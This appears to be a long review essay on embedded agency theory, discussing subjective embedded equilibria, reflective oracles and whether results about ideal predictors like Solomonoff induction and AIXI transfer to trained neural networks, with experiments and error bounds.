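A Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player deviates, the others carry on as before. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces Nash equilibrium with a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its own choices are linked to those of others, and what actually happens does not contradict those beliefs. The paper proves that in repeated games with known rewards and visible moves, its agents approach such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and never rule out any history. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are unlinked, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about Nash equilibrium.

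Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to mutual cooperation and $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the player is certain that if it defects, the other will too. It therefore expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. In the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the player's beliefs match actual play exactly.

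This isn't even a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no player expects to gain by disobeying the mediator while the others still follow their recommendations, but here a player would expect to gain by defecting.

The weakness of this equilibrium is that it depends on what players believe about defections that never happen. If the player instead gives the probability $\varepsilon$ to defecting while the other cooperates, it expects 3 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If the players only ever cooperate, they cannot learn which belief is right. Two unrelated players could also keep cooperating because each wrongly believes that the other will mirror its choice. The team therefore defines a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all players use the same given distribution to work out what a deviation would imply. This makes their expectations consistent,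 but the distribution itself still has to be justified.

A defender of causal decision theory would reject the whole approach, because they think an agent should consider only what its action causes. Cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate, so defecting is still better by 1. The Google team chose evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate. That is a reason to study the theory, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that defecting is the rational choice.

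### A second way to supply a grain of truth

The convergence theorem needs a class of universes that includes those containing these agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the Google team extends reflective oracles to supply such a class. The team also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that one exists. Agents have to build their predictions from an oracle's separate answers, whereas the inductor is itself a universal predictor, and the programs it predicts may use it as their own predictor. Commenting on the paper, Wyeth placed the inductor "halfway" between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction.

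The new inductor is another existence construction, so it brings these agents no closer to running on a computer. But it shows that a theory of this kind needs some consistent fixed point for mutual prediction, which doesn't have to come from a reflective oracle.

### Who has reused the constructions

The case that these constructions last is strongest for reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced them for other purposes. Eight years later, Self-AIXI needed a class of policies that included its own, and the oracles supplied one. Researchers have kept working on reflective oracles since, for example in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

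However, the people involved overlap a great deal. Hutter is an author of the Self-AIXI paper, the Google paper, and both 2025 papers by Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom he advises. Leike and Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles, are also authors of one of Wyeth's two papers. Researchers tend to reuse their own tools, so most of this work is weak evidence that anyone else needs them.

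The Google team's comments in the forum discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* provide better evidence. One author explained that the team mainly wanted to understand learning among several agents, found a coherent theory hard to formalize, and ended up with AIXI and reflective oracles as starting points. Another listed the work of Demski and Garrabrant, Kalai and Lehrer's papers from the 1990s, Leike's work on reflective oracles, and the group's own experiments on systems that predict their actions.

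The same author wrote that the team had not known of Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 paper because it had done most of its work before that paper appeared. Hutter's name is on both papers, so this presumably describes the project before he joined. Wyeth reported that he had been in contact with the team for the previous few months, and that it had independently reached the idea of a joint distribution with a grain of truth. Two groups reaching the same tool from different problems is better evidence of its value than one group reusing it. The groups have since begun to collaborate, so their future work will be weaker independent support.

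Fewer later theories build on logical induction. The clearest example is the auction among hypotheses that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer designed; Demski had worked closely with Garrabrant. Wyeth wants to give his agent knowledge of itself through logical statements, but he suggests assigning them probabilities with an uncomputable method by Hutter and others rather than with logical induction. He expects a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about computations to be very hard to find. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach, which does not assign probabilities to the results of computations, seems more promising to him.

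Wyeth also no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address the problems of an agent with limited computing power, since an agent with unlimited power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. He acknowledges the risk of building a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computable universe must have such limits. He replies that some problems of being part of the world have nothing to do with those limits. That is true of the radiation robot, which would face the same difficulty with a faster computer, but it is less convincing for Soares's box, where the difficulty is that thinking produces heat.

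## Whether results about ideal agents apply to trained networks

In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, Nate Showell compared the field with string theory. String theorists study energies far beyond the reach of experiments, and he thinks theorists of agency similarly study extreme intelligence. In his view, both groups fit their models to familiar particles or existing AI systems, and neither makes predictions that anyone can test soon.

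### The case against transfer

One argument against applying these results to neural networks is based on how the networks are trained. AIXI compares the expected rewards of all its possible plans and picks the best. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that improve its score, and keeps whatever structure happens to score well. An anonymous critic in the same discussion quotes Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the system pursues. If so, a theorem about an agent that maximizes expected reward might not describe anything in the network.

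A network that behaves like an ideal reasoner may still work differently inside. For example, after 01010101, a Solomonoff mixture predicts 0, and so does a program that only counts which symbol has usually followed a 1. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies this point to language models, arguing that good compression is necessary for broad predictive ability but not enough to show that a model approximates Solomonoff induction.

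Theorems about unlimited time and all programs also seem to imply nothing about a particular network. Most don't give convergence rates, so they are compatible with anything the network does in any finite time. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg found in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. More recently, in *Solomonoff Induction*, he has questioned whether the theory can serve as an ideal for machine learning.

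The anonymous critic also argues that theorists developed their main ideas about agents well before deep learning became dominant, and that none of these ideas depends on the architecture or data of the systems built later. Even *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which builds on AIXI, credits recent gains in mathematics and programming to large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the constructions did not guide designers to today's strongest systems. It is weaker evidence that results about ideal agents fail to apply to trained networks, because a theory can describe a machine that people built without it, as thermodynamics did for steam engines a century after engineers began running them.

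Richard Ngo criticised the general outlook in his essay *Realism about rationality*. A reader replied that early astronomers who looked for a simple law of planetary motion eventually succeeded, even though their first guess, that planets move in circles, was wrong. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe with mathematics. He argued that sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors predicting which companies will succeed, learn more from trying things than from ever more elegant equations. In a later comment under Altair's post, he wrote that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

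### Altair's reply

Altair answered Showell that he wants to explain agency in general, not construct a theory of idealized superintelligent systems, and that he wants the explanation to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years, he does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so he has nothing to test. He would not be surprised if he needed a few more years. Showell replied that he had been describing the field's method, not its goal, and that he would like to see the predictions when they exist.

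Altair's answer is reasonable as an account of early research, but it offers no evidence that results about ideal agents apply to trained networks. It is also in some tension with his statement that existing models do not display the phenomenon he is studying, since models that don't display it would be a poor place to test his theory.

Another commenter, aysja, pointed out that information theory and Turing machines came from mathematical and philosophical reasoning, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The anonymous critic replied that such theories lasted because scientists later tested them empirically. Both points seem right. Reasoning can supply a concept, but someone has to examine a trained network to find out whether the concept fits it.

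Because of how language models learn, Wyeth expected them to predict the outputs of random programs reasonably well without special training. When he offered Showell this prediction, someone had already checked it.

### Why training on prediction leads to a mixture

A language model's loss on each prediction depends on the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Training lowers the average loss.

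Suppose half of the training sequences are fair coin tosses and the other half are all 1s. Out of 1,600 sequences, 800 are all 1s, and about 100 of the coin sequences start with three 1s. Of these 900 sequences, about 850 continue with another 1. After seeing three 1s, a network gets the lowest average loss by assigning a probability of 850/900, or about 94 per cent, to another 1.

A Bayesian who knew about both sources would give the same answer. After three 1s, the source that produces only 1s has a probability of 8/9, so the predicted probability of another 1 is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, again about 94 per cent. The network learned to give this answer by matching the frequencies in the data, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

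The same holds for any number of sources. Let $\xi$ be their mixture, with each source weighted by how often it supplies a training sequence, and let $\rho$ be the network. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the average loss on sequences of $n$ symbols as

$$\mathcal L_n(\rho)=H(\xi_{1:n})+D^{\,n}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the data are and is the same for every network. The second is the extra loss that results when the network's predictions differ from the mixture's, and it is zero only if they agree on everything that can occur in training. If the sources are programs written by tossing a coin for each bit, $\xi$ is a Solomonoff mixture. Nobody can compute that mixture, but it is easy to sample from an approximation by feeding random bits to a universal machine, running it for a limited time and recording the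 output.

This partly answers the argument about training. A process that keeps whatever scores well will approach an ideal if the ideal is the only way to get the best score. But the network must also be able to represent the mixture, and training must find the right weights. The mixture also reflects the training data, which people wrote and which need not favour short programs.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) argues that predicting text from a large and diverse collection nevertheless has a similar effect. On this account, a trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes a text, but its predictions change as if it were updating beliefs about what produced the text. Researchers call this ability to pick up a pattern from the input in-context learning, and *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al.,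 2025) connects it with the preference for simple explanations.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this directly in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on sequences of up to 256 symbols. These included transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

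The first test used data generated by random context trees, the hypotheses that MC-AIXI-CTW uses, because context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture, which is the ideal predictor for such data. After training, the largest transformer matched this mixture, and the largest LSTM came close.

They then generated data with random programs in a small language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and had 200 memory cells. For comparison, they calculated an upper limit on the Solomonoff mixture's loss from the program that had produced each sequence. For example, if all seven instructions are equally likely, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of about $2^{-56}$, so the mixture's total loss on the program's output is at most about 56 bits.

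All the networks had an average loss below this limit, although they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better. But the limit is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge. Many other programs may produce the same output, so the mixture's real loss might be only 30 bits. A network with a loss of 50 bits would then be below the limit but still far from the ideal.

Some of what the networks learned carried over to other data. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs benefited most on the context trees.

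The transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training, including context-tree sequences of 1,024 symbols, on which LSTMs did best. Context tree weighting does not have this weakness. The large transformer had therefore matched the mixture's predictions without learning a method that works at every length. This supports the argument that similar behaviour need not come from a similar mechanism. The result is consistent with the formula for the loss, which covers only training lengths. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

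### Experiments from 2025

Wyeth asked the opposite question, whether a network trained on ordinary text can predict the outputs of random programs. In *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, he describes a one-week project with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. He generated 10,000 binary program outputs, gave them to the models as comma-separated digits, and allowed only 0 or 1 as a prediction. For comparison, he used another 10,000 outputs to train simple models that predict from the last few symbols. He also trained a transformer on random programs for 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the one Grau-Moya and colleagues trained.

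The specially trained transformer did best by a small margin, and every GPT-2 model easily beat the simple models. Wyeth had set out to refute the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, and these results could have counted against it but did not. However, the larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than the smaller ones, though they had a slight advantage on long sequences. We would expect size to help if the models were approaching the ideal. Wyeth suggests that larger models may have learned stronger biases from text that do not suit this task. He leaves open whether the models approximate the ideal or "do something else" that happens to work.

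A commenter suggested that a language model might instead search for patterns in a space where simple patterns take up exponentially more room than complicated ones. Even if it guessed at random until a pattern fitted, its predictions would then look somewhat like those of the Solomonoff mixture. In that case, GPT-2's success would show that the model can express a very wide range of patterns, but not that it weighs programs as Solomonoff induction does.

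Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained transformers on the output of random computations and tested them on other data, including real text and code. He made the training data by passing random characters through LSTMs with random weights, and fed some of the results through further random LSTMs. The transformers learned to predict sequences of 512 characters from an alphabet of 256, for which blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. During training, he tested them on six simple datasets they had never seen.

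The networks with random pretraining beat blind guessing on all six datasets, and larger networks did better. On some datasets they beat the best simple model that predicts from up to five previous characters. They did worse than that model on some of Bloem's artificial datasets, even though he had designed those datasets so that a better solution existed. When he trained the networks further on real data, they learned faster and generalized better than networks without the random pretraining.

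Bloem also proves that $n$ passes through random LSTMs cover everything a universal machine can output in $n$ steps, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of passes. If one random LSTM in a thousand performed the required step, a hundred passes would weaken the guarantee by almost 1,000 bits. The real proportion is presumably far smaller. The theorem explains why random computation is a sensible source of training data, but the evidence that it helps in practice comes from his experiments.

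Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result from another large experiment in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*. They trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images or audio, and on combinations of these. The networks learned to compress the kinds of data they had trained on, but transfer to other kinds was generally weak, unlike in large foundation models, which are networks pretrained on broad data for many later uses. A Solomonoff mixture that has processed only text can still learn the patterns in an audio file, with a total loss limited by the length of a program that generates the file. The small transformers evidently lack this ability. Large models might transfer better because of their size, their data or both.

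### Proofs that claim more

Some papers claim a much closer connection. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present a theorem that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. They show how to use the model to construct a program that reproduces any given text, and they interpret training as a search for the shortest such program. But an ordinary file compressor also gives such a program if the decompressor is joined to the compressed file. Better predictions give shorter programs, but it does not follow that training finds the shortest one, or that the model weighs rival programs by their length.

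*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concerns networks trained with a penalty on the size of their weights. It proves that as the task becomes infinitely complex, the network with the lowest total of loss and penalty compresses its data optimally, in the sense that the ratio of its code length to the shortest possible one tends to 1. If the shortest code took a million bits and the network's took 1,000 more, the ratio would be only 1.001, yet the network could still miss a great deal of structure. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which ordinary training may not do.

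### What a small error can cost

A real network only approximates the mixture, so it matters how much of the ideal's guarantee survives. If a source $\mu$ has weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error on it is at most about $0.7\log_2(1/w_\mu)$. Li and Teng prove that if the network's average loss is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum, its total squared error is at most

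$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The second term is also provably unavoidable in general, apart from a constant factor. It makes little difference for a common source but can be enormous for a rare one.

Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a source that begins with a distinctive string and then outputs 0 forever. No other source produces that string. A network predicts perfectly, except that it treats the 10,000 symbols after the string as coin tosses. Because the string is rare, this raises the network's average loss by at most 0.01 bits per sequence. On the rare source, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most 14, but the network's is about 5,000.

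The network's weighted average extra error over all sources is at most $0.7\eta$, which here is less than 0.01. A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail badly on rare tasks. One possible remedy is to give a rare group of tasks a fixed share of the training data, such as 1 per cent. The theorem's bound for that group then depends on that share rather than on how rare the tasks are elsewhere.

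Li and Teng disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. The rare-string example is easy to verify by hand, so the main warning does not depend on the longer proofs.

### Agents that act on a network's predictions

An agent that plans with a trained predictor also chooses which situations the predictor will face. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that rare tasks and rare actions can compound each other. Suppose the network fails on the rare source only after an action that the training data contain once in a hundred opportunities. The same 0.01 bits of extra loss then allow a million bad predictions instead of 10,000.

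Suwandi also bounds the error in the value the network assigns to a plan, compared with the value under the ideal mixture. Rewards add up to at most 1. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the plan leads somewhere more than $c$ times as common under the plan as in training. The error is then at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

If $c$ is 100, $\eta$ is 0.0001 bits and $\delta$ is 2 per cent, the value is off by at most about 0.08. But a low training loss does not limit $\delta$. A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to favour situations where the network overestimates the value, and these may be rare in the training data.

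A network can also be too pessimistic. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action has a 50 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1, and another action has a 90 per cent chance of giving the same reward. The training data contain only the safe action. The network predicts that action's chance of reward exactly, so its training loss is as low as possible, but it happens to give the other action only a 10 per cent chance. The agent therefore always chooses the safe action and gets 0.4 less reward per decision, on average, than it would from the other. AIXI with a dogmatic prior makes the same mistake with its levers, but in the network gaps in the data are enough to cause it, without anyone contriving a prior.

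### Foundation models as agents that predict themselves

When a language model acts as an agent, its own outputs and the responses from users or software form a single sequence, and pretraining has taught it to predict both kinds of text. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore calls its embedded Bayesian agents "an appealing theoretical model organism" for agents based on foundation models. If the comparison holds, two copies of the same language model might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

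The argument that a low loss leads to a Bayesian mixture does not cover the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining, as the Google team itself acknowledges. Developers use the pretrained predictor as a starting point for the agent's policy, then adjust it according to what earned reward in the past. Its probabilities for its own actions then reflect what training rewarded and are no longer purely forecasts.

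Drawing on Wyeth and Hutter's work on joint AIXI, Suwandi also points out that a model of whole transcripts may lack the guarantees of a model that predicts only how the world responds to actions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* announces only mathematical results, so its comparison with foundation models still needs testing on trained systems. One could ask a model to predict its own move and its opponent's in a game, telling it in some trials that the opponent is an exact copy of itself and in others that the opponent is an unrelated model. If the theory applies, the two predictions should be closely linked only when the opponent is a copy, and the model's choices should reflect the link. The game would have to be unfamiliar, because language models were probably trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and might just repeat them.

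### Theorems, predictions and warnings

Some impossibility theorems apply fully to trained networks, because every network meets their conditions. A network with fixed weights is a program, so Putnam's procedure produces a computable sequence that the network fails to predict. This is true of every computable predictor, so it does not help anyone choose between networks.

Guarantees of good performance are harder to transfer. Sterkenburg's result rules out keeping the ideal's optimality over unlimited time, and Suwandi proves that no single computable predictor can stay within a fixed total loss of the ideal at every length. At a fixed length, Li and Teng's bounds can hold, but only for a network whose loss is close to the minimum. Researchers can check this condition for context trees, where they can calculate the minimum, but not for text, because nobody knows how unpredictable text is.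 Suwandi notes that a low measured loss does not show that a network meets the condition, and that earlier arguments linking language models with Solomonoff induction do not show it for any deployed model.

A theory of ideal agents can suggest a prediction about a trained network, and an experiment can confirm it without proof that the network meets a theorem's conditions. This kind of transfer has the best evidence so far. An experiment confirmed Wyeth's prediction about GPT-2, and Bloem found that training on random computation helps with real data. The evidence is modest, because GPT-2 is old and small by current standards and the simple models were weak baselines, but both cases provide the kind of testable prediction about existing systems that Showell had asked for.

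A warning about ideal agents applies to trained ones when it shows designers what to look for. One such warning is AIXI's failure to try the better lever. Suwandi's example shows that an agent can fail in the same way even if its network has a perfect training score, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare the actions that trained agents avoid with the actions missing from their training data, and then make the agents try some of the avoided actions.

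### A test that could separate the two sides

The two sides disagree about what a network does with unfamiliar patterns, and why. More measurements of average loss will not settle this, because both sides can accept that a network with nearly the lowest possible loss agrees with the mixture on common training data. Failures on rare data would not settle it either, since under Li and Teng's theorem, an approximate mixture can fail there too.

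*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* favours a method that could help, which is to run very many small programs and count how often each output appears. These counts can be used to estimate the weights in a Solomonoff mixture for short strings. A language with seven instructions has about 40 million programs of nine instructions, few enough for a computer to run each one for 1,000 steps.

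The researchers could then look for sequences on which short programs and simple counting make different predictions. An example is 0, 1, 00, 1, 000, 1, 0000, 1, 00000, written without the commas. A short program that adds one 0 to each successive run predicts a 1 next. But 000 has been followed by 0 three times and by 1 twice, so a model that uses only the last three symbols gives 0 the higher probability. This pattern probably appears in the training text, so the test would need thousands of less obvious ones.

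If a language model approximates the mixture, its preferences should closely follow program length. When one continuation needs a program of 12 bits and another needs 15, the model should favor the first by about 8 to 1, after allowing for the choice of programming language. The fit should also improve in larger models. If the critics are right, the model's preferences should depend more on how common similar strings are in its training text, and program length should explain little more about them once researchers control for that.

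To address the argument about mechanism, researchers would also have to look inside a network. They could train one on a few known programs and search its internal activity for something that tracks each program's probability as evidence comes in. If changing that activity directly shifted the predictions as Bayes' rule requires, the network would be using a mixture, not just matching the predictions of one.
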